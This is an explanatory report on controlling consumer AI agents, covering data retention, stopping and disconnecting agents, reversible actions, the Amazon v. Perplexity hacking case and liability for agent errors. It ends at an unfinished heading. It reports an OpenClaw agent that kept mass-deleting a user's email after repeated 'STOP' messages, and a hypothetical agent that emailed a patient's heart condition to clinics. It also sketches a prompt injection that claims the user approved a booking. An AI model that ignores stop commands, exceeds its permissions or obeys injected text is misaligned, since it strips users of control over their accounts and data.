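OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, and then removed them from its systems within 90 days. The limit was also 90 days for Operator, compared with 30 days for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI said it needed the longer period to combat misuse, according to AINews' *OpenAI’s Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*.

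The extra time was of little use to the user. Under the general rule in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it. Someone who deleted their chats and then found an unfamiliar charge would have lost their evidence, while OpenAI might still hold a copy.

In its user guide, OpenAI sets no separate retention period for screenshots from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work and refers users to their general data settings. OpenAI still erases ordinary chats within 30 days after a user deletes them, unless it has to keep them longer for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the account. It is unclear whether the agent's screenshots now follow that rule or the older 90-day rule.

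OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each of the company's dots has its own computer. Grantham-Philips reported that users can stop a dot and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but that this doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received. Users can ask OpenAI to show, correct or delete their personal information, though their rights depend on where they live.

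Meta says it keeps a full audit trail of what Muse did, according to Techlicious. It also lets users delete their message history. Deletion either removes the matching entries from the trail, which makes it incomplete, or leaves a record of the deleted messages.

Users can also lose a record when a product shuts down. When OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in August 2026, users' browsing history did not transfer automatically. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI advised them to save important pages before August 9.

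Deletion periods matter more when other people can read the material. OpenAI allowed a limited number of its staff and outside service providers to see ChatGPT agent's content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle legal matters or improve the models. It logged each access. OpenAI also paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*.

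Meta's policy bars its staff from looking at users' Muse data, although they technically could. The promised version, with a key that only the user holds, would prevent this access. But if the audit trail is stored on the encrypted machine, Meta could no longer produce it for a court, and users could withhold it when it counted against them.

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent is contradictory about training. One passage says OpenAI may use people's content to improve its models unless they have opted out, while another says it may use Plus and Pro subscribers' content only if they have opted in. The page also explains how to turn training off, which fits an opt-out policy better. Turning it off keeps new conversations, including their screenshots, out of training, but OpenAI makes no such promise on the page about earlier ones. OpenAI excludes business customers' content by default. The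 training setting also covers saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

Muse users can also opt out of training, and Meta says it keeps their conversations and the data on the agent's virtual machine out of its advertising systems (Gear Live, 2026). Barrett found that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default.

### Ferguson on audit trails

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said that "audit trails tell the real story" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). According to Brinsa, Ferguson was objecting to talk of AI systems slipping out of human control, and said that when companies had made such claims, the audit trails later showed that the system had done what it was told.

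That claim about past incidents doesn't fit all of them. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules, as Brinsa points out, but it never exceeded its access. Ferguson also didn't say what a log must contain or how long a company must keep it. He wanted to rely on the FTC's existing powers and said this was not the time for new laws.

Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, argues that Ferguson's remark creates a "de facto federal standard". In his view, companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied, or they will struggle to defend themselves under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Brinsa expects companies to need something like a chain of custody, the documented handling that courts expect for physical evidence. But he stresses that no rule, statute or court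 decision yet supports Ferguson's view.

The commentators' advice is sensible for a company that expects an investigation. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the FTC has opened one into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, covering agent safety controls and the handling of consumer data. A provider doesn't necessarily break the law by keeping limited records, but it faces more legal risk if it promises customers a full audit trail and doesn't keep one, because the FTC can already act against deceptive claims. An explicit duty to keep records would need legislation such as the proposed AI AGENT Act.

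## Stopping the agent, withdrawing access and undoing its actions

A user who finds an unwanted action in an agent's history may want to stop the agent from taking further steps, revoke its access to an account, delete the data it has collected, or reverse the action. Products often offer a single button, labelled "Stop" or "Disconnect", and users can easily overestimate what it does.

Suppose a woman asks an agent with access to her mailbox to find a dentist who can see her this month. To speed things up, the agent emails clinics her old dental file, which mentions a heart condition. She notices after the third email.

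| What she does | What she achieves | What she doesn't achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts the run | The fourth clinic gets no email | The agent can open her mailbox again in its next task |
| Disconnects the mailbox | The agent can't read or send mail through that connection | The agent's memory may still include the heart condition |
| Deletes the chat and the memory | The agent can't use the file in later tasks | Three clinics still have it |
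| Asks the clinics to delete the emails | Some of them may agree | She can't make anyone forget what they read |

The order also matters. If she disconnects the mailbox before stopping the run, the agent still has the file and could upload it through the next clinic's website.

### When an agent ignores "stop"

The best-known case of an agent that carried on comes from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, where alignment means the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on her Mac mini and instructed through a messaging app. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox.

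Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a session when the model's context is full. The shortened version left out her instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

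The agent began to clear out old mail in bulk, and one of its commands carried the comment "Nuclear option". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise will do little to prevent a repeat unless the agent saves it where compaction can't remove it.

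How much mail she lost is less clear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails, and the agent's comments mention "trash", so she may have been able to restore some messages.

Ending the processes worked because it stopped the loop that runs the model. A typed message only adds more text for the model to interpret, and the model may not act on it. OpenClaw may have had an easier way to do this. According to a second-hand account in 3DTested, readers told Yue that the software has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, none of her four messages used the exact wording. Few people would remember an exact command while an agent empties their inbox, so a stop control should be a button outside the conversation.

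Yue could also have tried to cancel the agent's mail access from her phone, through her mail account's security settings. The mail service would then have rejected further commands, though perhaps not immediately. Better still, she could have given the agent read-only access from the start, since she wanted only suggestions and those don't require permission to delete anything. The mail service would then have blocked deletions even after the agent lost her instruction.

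Users can't stop a cloud agent by shutting down their own computer. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the Cowork agent keeps working when the user closes their laptop, and closing the desktop app cuts off its access to the user's files but doesn't end a cloud session. Stopping one run of a scheduled task also doesn't cancel later runs. In June, Anthropic (2026) fixed a fault in which Cowork's scheduled tasks left earlier processes running after each run.

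Even an agent that stops immediately can leave a task partly done. For example, it may have booked a flight but not yet the hotel. The user needs to know what it has finished and what it hasn't before deciding whether to let it continue.

### What happens when a user disconnects a connector

Most connectors use a standard called OAuth. When the user signs in, the platform typically gives the provider two tokens. The access token opens the account but often lasts only about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the provider exchanges it for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to keep signing in. Disconnecting affects each part of this arrangement differently:

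1. **The refresh token.** The provider should ask the platform to cancel it. If the provider merely deletes its own copy, any other copy still works. The user can also cancel the token on the platform's side, usually on a page that lists connected apps, and then doesn't have to rely on the provider.
2. **The access token.** Some platforms cancel it at the same time. Others let it run out, because their servers check only its signature and expiry time. A token with 50 minutes left may then work for another 50 minutes.
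3. **Running sessions.** A task in progress fails the next time it presents a dead token. But the agent still has whatever it has already loaded, and it may look for another way in, such as a browser.
4. **Copies.** Some connectors fetch data only on request, while others build an index, a searchable copy of the user's files. Mistral AI's *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?* explains that its email and calendar connectors are of the on-request kind, so there is no index to delete after disconnection.
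5. **Chats and memory.** Cancelling a token doesn't affect these. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that disconnecting an app does not automatically delete chats, saved files or memories, and that the user must delete each separately. The reverse is also true: deleting a conversation doesn't disconnect the app.

Other connections can also remain active. If someone has linked two mail accounts, disconnecting one leaves the other open. The disconnection also has to last. According to Anthropic's list of changes, since 5 June disconnecting a connector built into Claude's desktop app has signed it out and kept it disconnected after a restart. Before that, a connector could presumably reconnect.

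OAuth was not designed for AI agents. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft addressed to the group that maintains the standard, describes "fundamental mismatches" between what agents need and what OAuth offers. One difficulty is that a refresh token normally outlives the task the user granted it for. If a permission expires by itself, nobody has to remember to revoke it. Meta says users can limit Muse's permissions to a particular task, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

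### When the agent uses a logged-in browser

An agent in the user's own browser may have no token of its own to cancel. It uses the user's session cookie, so the platform can't block the agent without also blocking the user. The user can switch off the agent or remove its extension and stay signed in. Signing out of the site also ends the agent's access, but only until the user signs in again with the agent still active.

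A cloud browser has a separate session, which the user can end by signing out inside that browser. Some platforms also let users sign out other devices remotely, although the agent may appear in the list of devices as an unfamiliar computer. OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent, which it has since retired, to log out when they had finished and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. Signing out normally ends the session on the platform too. Clearing the data deletes the browser's copy of the login cookie, but the platform may keep accepting any other copy until the session ends.

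Neither step is enough if the agent has also stored the password, which Muse can do, because the agent could sign in again. The user also has to remove the password from the agent or change it on the platform. With a connector, the user can cancel the agent's access without changing the password.

### Permissions that users could not withdraw

In the survey of 21 proposed permission systems, Michael and Roesner found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Two of the six allow this only between sessions, so a user can't withdraw a permission partway through a long one. Another two systems learn rules from the user's decisions but give the user no way to prevent or undo what they have learned, so an approval given when tired could become a lasting rule. The count depends on what each proposal describes, and a research prototype may lack a settings menu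 only because nobody has built one yet. But revocation is hard to add later if the design assumes that permissions are permanent.

Commercial agents did better, as most of the five products that Michael and Roesner tested let users update their permissions over time. The researchers revoked each permission they had granted, repeated the task to see whether the agent now failed, and checked whether the menus showed the change.

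Claude Cowork was the exception. Michael and Roesner found no way for users to withdraw its access inside the app after letting it read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when reopened, although a notice had suggested otherwise. As far as they could tell, users could permanently remove the access only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

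Part of this finding is now out of date. On 23 June, a few weeks after the test, Anthropic added a way to delete Cowork sessions. Users can now remove sessions that still have a permission, but they also lose the history of what the agent did in them. Since October, new tasks on the Pro and Max plans have run in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that these sessions can reach only the folders a user has connected in the desktop app, and that Cowork checks each local file against the user's existing permissions. Neither that page nor the introductory guide explains how to disconnect a folder, so it remains unclear whether a user can withdraw access to one folder and keep the session.

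In *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), Zhang and Wang examined 18 commercial web agents and found that options for revocation were sometimes missing or deceptive. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, they also found a gap between the permissions users choose while working with an agent and the broader ones that take effect. For example, someone might click "allow once" for a single email while the connector's token continues to cover the whole mailbox. The summary doesn't report how many of the 18 agents had each problem, so it shows that such designs exist but not how common they are.

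### What the provider still has

Meta says each person decides how much access Muse gets, and it promised at the launch that users could disconnect apps "at any time" (The National, 2026). That promise covers future access. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists disconnecting a service and telling Muse to forget something as separate options, so disconnecting a mailbox may not make Muse forget what it has already read there.

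When users disconnect an app from Meta's AI glasses, however, Meta AI also removes the associated data, according to Meta's *How to disconnect apps from AI glasses*. Some users may want to disconnect an app without losing that data. For example, someone who disconnects a mailbox may still want the travel plan that the agent made from it. But a product could ask users, when they disconnect an app, whether they also want the data removed.

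Turning off memory sharing doesn't erase the information one of OpenAI's dots already has. To remove a single detail from ChatGPT itself, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the detail, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Meta warns that its general chatbot, Meta AI, may still mention a deleted detail if it came up in a recent chat.

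Ebrahim Bagheri told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen, and that it can be unclear how developers store older data. The user cannot take back anything the agent has passed on, such as the dental file in the three clinics' inboxes. The provider can delete its own copies, but the user has to trust that it has found them all. Because an agent can read a whole transaction history almost at once, disconnecting a bank account an hour later may prevent little.

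The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A "Disconnect" button beside the "Connect" button probably meets that requirement. The Cowork folder permission of mid-2026 would have failed it if Anthropic had relied on consent, because users could grant access with a click but might have to uninstall the app to end it.

Under Article 17, a company must also erase personal data without undue delay if the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. The provider can't then leave users to search chats, files and memories for the remaining data. Article 19 also requires it to inform anyone who received the data of the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But a provider that relies on its contract with the user may be able to keep data it still needs for the service. In that case, disconnecting an app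 doesn't by itself require the provider to erase data.

### Sorting actions by whether the user can undo them

Because some actions can't be undone, an agent can act freely where mistakes are easy to reverse and ask first where they aren't. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for agents that support people over long periods, suggests that routine, low-risk and reversible tasks may justify almost complete delegation. In a blog post on approval prompts, Crosley uses the term "commit point" for the point where an agent moves from reversible work to an action such as sending, paying or deleting. An approval request has to come before the commit point, because afterwards the user can only deal with the consequences.

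Actions on a personal account differ widely in this respect:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Label or archive an email | Yes, at any time | Confusion, if no record shows which messages the agent moved |
| Move a file to the bin | Yes, until the bin empties | A deadline the user missed in the meantime |
| Permanently delete a file | Only from a backup | The loss of any work done since that backup |
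| Order a pair of shoes | Usually, if the shop accepts a cancellation or return | Postage and lost time |
| Book a non-refundable room | Only if the host agrees | The cost |
| Send a message | Sometimes, within a short period | The recipient may have read or copied it |
| Give a stranger a home address | No | The stranger knows it |

Anthropic applies the rule in part. In every mode, Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files. But in Auto mode, a connector tool that the user has set to "Always allow" runs without the automated check unless the connector marks it as destructive. A connector's developer might not mark a tool for sending email as destructive, because it destroys nothing, even though a sent email is harder to take back than a deleted one is to restore from the bin.

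Anthropic is gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting for tools. If a user applies it to a tool that sends email, Claude should ask permission each time it uses the tool, whatever the mode. The setting covers only that tool, and the user cancels it by later choosing "Always allow", even from a phone.

Designers can also make more actions reversible. An agent could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, or save a copy of a file before changing it. The delay would be a nuisance when a reply is urgent, and it only helps if the user checks the email before it is sent. In OpenAI's early test, Operator set a medication reminder for the wrong date, an error that was easy to correct, but only if the user noticed it before missing a dose.

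Reading is the hardest action to classify as reversible or irreversible. Permission menus usually list it as the mild option, and ChatGPT has a permission level that lets the agent read without asking. An agent that only reads changes nothing in the account, so the user has nothing to restore, but if Bagheri is right, the user can't undo the reading either.

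## Whether the user's permission is enough for the platform

A platform may object to an agent that the user has authorised. For example, a shopper who lets an agent into their Amazon account is entitled to use the login, but the account is stored on Amazon's computers, and Amazon says its terms forbid unauthorised AI agents.

Whether an agent needs Amazon's permission as well as the user's depends partly on who counts as entering the user's account. If the user enters it and the agent is only their tool, Amazon has already given the user access, and the agent's provider may need no permission of its own. If the provider enters it, Amazon may be entitled to refuse access even though the user agreed. In August 2026, the first American appeals court to rule on this question decided that the user enters the account, but it limited its decision to one product and two anti-hacking laws.

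### Amazon sues Perplexity

The case concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents in its store about a year before the lawsuit (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Perplexity agreed, then started again with Comet. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier around its customers' private accounts. Its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past the barrier. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September to object.

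Amazon sued on 4 November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025)). The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information that way, and that there was a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing AI product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*.

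On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained there.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and its users had voluntarily shared their Facebook logins. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, but the company carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that this broke the CFAA, because a platform can withdraw an outsider's access even if users have permitted that access. Under that rule, Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' permission.

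Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit suspended it on 17 March (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), so the ban never took effect.

### Who accesses the account

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", Stockopedia reported. Perplexity compared its agent to the Safari browser, which fills in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser that displays pages, and that Perplexity had described Comet's agent as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Rijo (2026) notes in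 *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges did not choose between the comparisons.

Instead, they followed the data and the wording of the statute. Their decision of 4 August, written by Judge Milan Smith, reasons as follows:

1. To access a computer means to enter the system or a part of it, such as a folder. The court took this definition from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision.
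2. Perplexity's servers don't enter Amazon's. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests each page from Amazon itself. The agent sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, and the agent carries it out in the user's browser.
3. The agent can't be the one who accesses Amazon's computers, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" does so. That word covers people and companies, and the agent is a tool, however advanced it may be.
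4. The user accesses Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but those activities by themselves don't amount to entry.
5. Any remaining doubt counts against liability. The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were liable, its users might face criminal charges for helping it get in.

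The description in the second step is based on a brief by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others. The court said this brief explained the system "most clearly", as EFF later noted.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Calling the agent a tool doesn't settle who is using it, since the user sets the goal and Perplexity's servers work out how to reach it. The court saw Perplexity much like someone who gives a shopper directions over the phone without entering the shop. But a shopper can ignore bad directions, whereas Comet's agent can act on Perplexity's instructions without the user choosing each click. Amazon argued that servers which direct an agent through protected pages are not passive. The qualification "by themselves" would allow a later court to find that a provider controls its agent so closely that the provider itself enters.

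The judges also had to explain why *Power Ventures* didn't decide the case. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, that opinion dealt mainly with authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. The facts also differed because Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Perplexity had cited cases in its favour, and the court considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to users. Comet's agent is more active than that extension, but in both cases the company's servers never contacted the platform's.

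The rule in *Power Ventures* therefore still applies. An outsider can't rely on users' consent to enter a platform's computers after the platform has told it to stop. The rule didn't apply to Perplexity because the court didn't regard Perplexity as having entered the platform's computers.

The Californian claim failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the agent would make shopping worse, for example by missing the best price, but the judges thought users would blame the agent they had chosen. They wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

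Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that the judges had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court denied the request on 10 September.

### What Amazon can still do

Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, the judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers worked. The ruling depends on how those servers work. If Amazon proved that they contacted its store directly, the second step of the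 court's reasoning would fail.

The judges also stressed that their ruling was narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The ruling leaves open claims in contract and in tort, which covers wrongs such as damage to property. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists several possible claims, including trespass (here, interference with Amazon's servers) and tortious interference (which can cover persuading customers to break a contract).

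Breach-of-contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. The data company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn pages, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this was not access "without authorization". A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and Amazon's customers are the people who most clearly agreed to its terms. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through terms of service "for its users". In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users. A shop would probably rather block an agent or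 close an account than sue its customers. Still, a customer's permission can protect Perplexity under hacking law while putting the customer in breach of their agreement with Amazon.

The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve any agent. Amazon lost its court order against Perplexity, but the decision doesn't stop it from using technical means to block agents.

### If the agent runs on the provider's computer

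The Ninth Circuit did not rule on agents such as Muse that run in the provider's cloud, so any conclusion about them is an inference from the court's reasoning.

When a user asks a cloud agent to order shoes from a shop where they have an account, the provider's machine requests the page, sends the session cookie and submits the order. The fact that helped Perplexity most was that the user's computer stood between the provider and the shop. That is not true here, so the arrangement looks closer to *Power Ventures*. If a court found that the provider had entered the account, the user's permission would probably not be enough once the shop had told the provider to stop. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined.

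The provider would still have a defence, because the agent is a tool wherever it runs, the user gives the instruction, and the worry about exposing users to criminal charges still applies. Goldman mentions the *Cablevision* case, in which the court held that customers of a remote video recording service made the copies, because they pressed the button. A cloud provider could argue that its users likewise access the shop themselves, through a computer it lends them. But *Cablevision* was about copyright, and a person who presses "record" leaves far less to the provider than one who asks an agent to choose and buy shoes.

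A cloud provider is therefore probably at greater risk under the CFAA than Perplexity was, though the platform would still have to prove the rest of its claim, including the loss of $5,000. Cooley also warns that agents carry more risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay, and Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other companies' websites. Connectors are an exception in practice, because the platform gives its own permission by issuing the access token, at least until it cancels the token.

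That advice could leave users worse off, because a cloud browser is easier to keep separate from their other accounts than an agent in their own browser. Under the ruling, however, a provider has a legal reason to prefer running the agent on the user's machine.

### Whether agents should identify themselves

A browser usually sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Perplexity chose not to use this string to show when Comet's agent was active. Amazon wanted the signal because it would have made the agent easy to block, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

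Perplexity had reason to expect a block, since Modern Retail (2025) reported in November 2025 that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information from websites. Site owners often put such rules in a file called robots.txt, where they list automated visitors by name and ask them to stay away. The file can't single out an agent that gives no name. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that this is why Amazon turned to its Conditions of Use against Muse. From 20 September, customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup about an unauthorised agent and the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

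Amazon has a good case for requiring agents to identify themselves. A shop that can't tell agents from customers will find it harder to trace a wrong order or to stop a faulty agent active in thousands of accounts. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents that go wrong. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

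Amazon also objects that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Even if Meta hides them from the agent, as it says it does, Amazon has no say in how Meta protects them. The appeals court found Amazon's security argument less persuasive, mainly because Amazon had offered limited evidence of the risk. Better evidence could strengthen the argument in a later case.

Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as the user it works for (Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). If customers may choose their own browser, it seems odd for a shop to decide whether they can use software to compare prices. The EFF adds that big companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that make helpful tools, and that the threat worries even developers whose tools let people use websites in new ways.

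Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It sells advertising to companies that want shoppers to see their products, and it offers its own AI shopping assistants. SiliconANGLE put the advertising revenue at risk in the tens of billions of dollars. Yona reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Amazon disputes that advertising is its motive, and it may well have both concerns. But a platform that can exclude any agent it recognises can exclude competitors' agents as well as dangerous ones.

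The dispute matters well beyond shopping. Groups representing airlines and news publishers, as well as retailers, filed briefs in the appeal, according to SCC Online.

Users can be free to choose an agent without hiding it from the shop. Disclosure also protects them, because an order the shop has marked as an agent's is easier to dispute than one that appears to be their own. Agents should therefore identify themselves, but a duty to do so would be fairer if platforms could refuse them only for good reasons, such as a demonstrated security risk. Limiting refusals in this way would probably require a new law in the United States, and the proposed AI AGENT Act contains a right of delegation.

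### The Doubao phone assistant in China

A similar conflict arose in China in December 2025, when ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, released a preview of a phone assistant based on its Doubao chatbot. The assistant came on a ZTE handset and could tap and type in other companies' apps on the user's behalf. Users soon reported that WeChat was logging them out, and other apps restricted the assistant as well. Within days, ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and limited its use in banking and payment apps and in some games.

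ByteDance's assistant operated apps on the user's own phone with the user's permission, an arrangement similar to the one that helped Perplexity in court. That did not help ByteDance, because the app companies could stop their apps from working with the assistant. ByteDance backed down, which ended the immediate dispute in the app companies' favour but left open the legal question of whose permission counts.

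## Who bears the loss when the agent does something wrong

ByteDance ended its conflict with the app companies by switching features off. That does not help a user whose agent has already spent their money, and someone has to bear that loss.

An agent causes a loss if the loss would not have happened without its action. Responsibility is a judgement about who ought to answer for the loss, perhaps because they built the agent badly or ignored a warning. Liability is a legal duty to pay, and it can fall on someone other than the party who caused the loss or is responsible for it. If a thief empties a bank account, the thief caused the loss and is responsible for it, but the bank may have to repay most of it. An AI agent can cause a loss, but a court can't order it to pay because it has no money and no legal existence of its own. The cost falls on the user, the provider, the seller, a bank or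 a bystander.

### One booking, five kinds of error

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Suppose that a woman in Ohio makes this request and expects to pay about $600 for two nights. The agent books a non-refundable suite for $2,400. Several kinds of error could lead to that booking:

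| Type of error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | She gave no budget, and the agent took "good" to mean five stars |
| Model mistake | The agent misread $2,400 as $240 |
| Overreach | She had set a limit of $600, or had asked only for suggestions |
| Prompt injection | Text on a web page told AI assistants that their users had already approved the suite |
| Stolen agent session | A thief took over her agent and booked the suite for himself |

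The categories overlap. An agent may break a spending limit because it misread a price, and it isn't always clear whether the instruction was ambiguous or the model made a mistake. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes an agent that books a flight within every limit the user set, but leaves the passenger one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never asked for a connection long enough to make, but any human travel agent would have known to look for one, so this seems closer to a model mistake. The request for a "good hotel" is harder to classify, since some travellers would have been delighted with the suite.

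### Whether the booking binds her

American law has long allowed programs to make contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Section 14, as enacted in Minnesota, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*). An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. This definition is much older than foundation agents, but it fits both the hotel's booking system and the woman's AI agent.

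Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also applies in New York, a contract similarly doesn't fail just because a program helped make it. But the Act adds a condition that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither statute explains when an AI agent's choice counts as its user's, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the proposed AI AGENT Act doesn't either.

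The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an older and influential summary of the American rules on people who act for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, it is as if the woman had booked the suite herself, since she had told the agent to book something.

She could try to get out of the contract by arguing that it was a mistake. Courts sometimes release a buyer from a contract because of a serious mistake, mainly when the seller knew or should have known about it. But $2,400 is an ordinary price for two nights in a New York suite, and the hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake. Her case would be stronger if the agent had booked 20 rooms for one guest. It would be stronger still if the hotel itself had planted the text that misled the agent, since a seller can't normally hold a buyer to a deal it got by deception.

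UETA also lets a person undo an error made while dealing with someone else's program, if that program gave no chance to correct it. The rule suits a shopper who types 100 instead of 10. It fits the hotel case poorly, because the error came from the woman's own program, and most booking sites show a summary before payment. In the EU, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but not from a hotel booking for specific dates.

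So she probably owes the hotel $2,400. A private spending limit wouldn't change that, because the hotel couldn't see it, but a limit sent with the order might. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the law firm FBT Gibbons describes, uses cryptographic signatures to tie a purchase to the consumer's stated limits. A hotel that received a signed limit of $600 and still accepted a $2,400 order could hardly claim to have been misled about what she wanted.

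Section 14 also covers deals between a program and a person. If Matt Robb had lived in Minnesota, Muse's deal with the keyboard buyer could have bound Robb to sell at the price Muse accepted.

### If she paid by debit card

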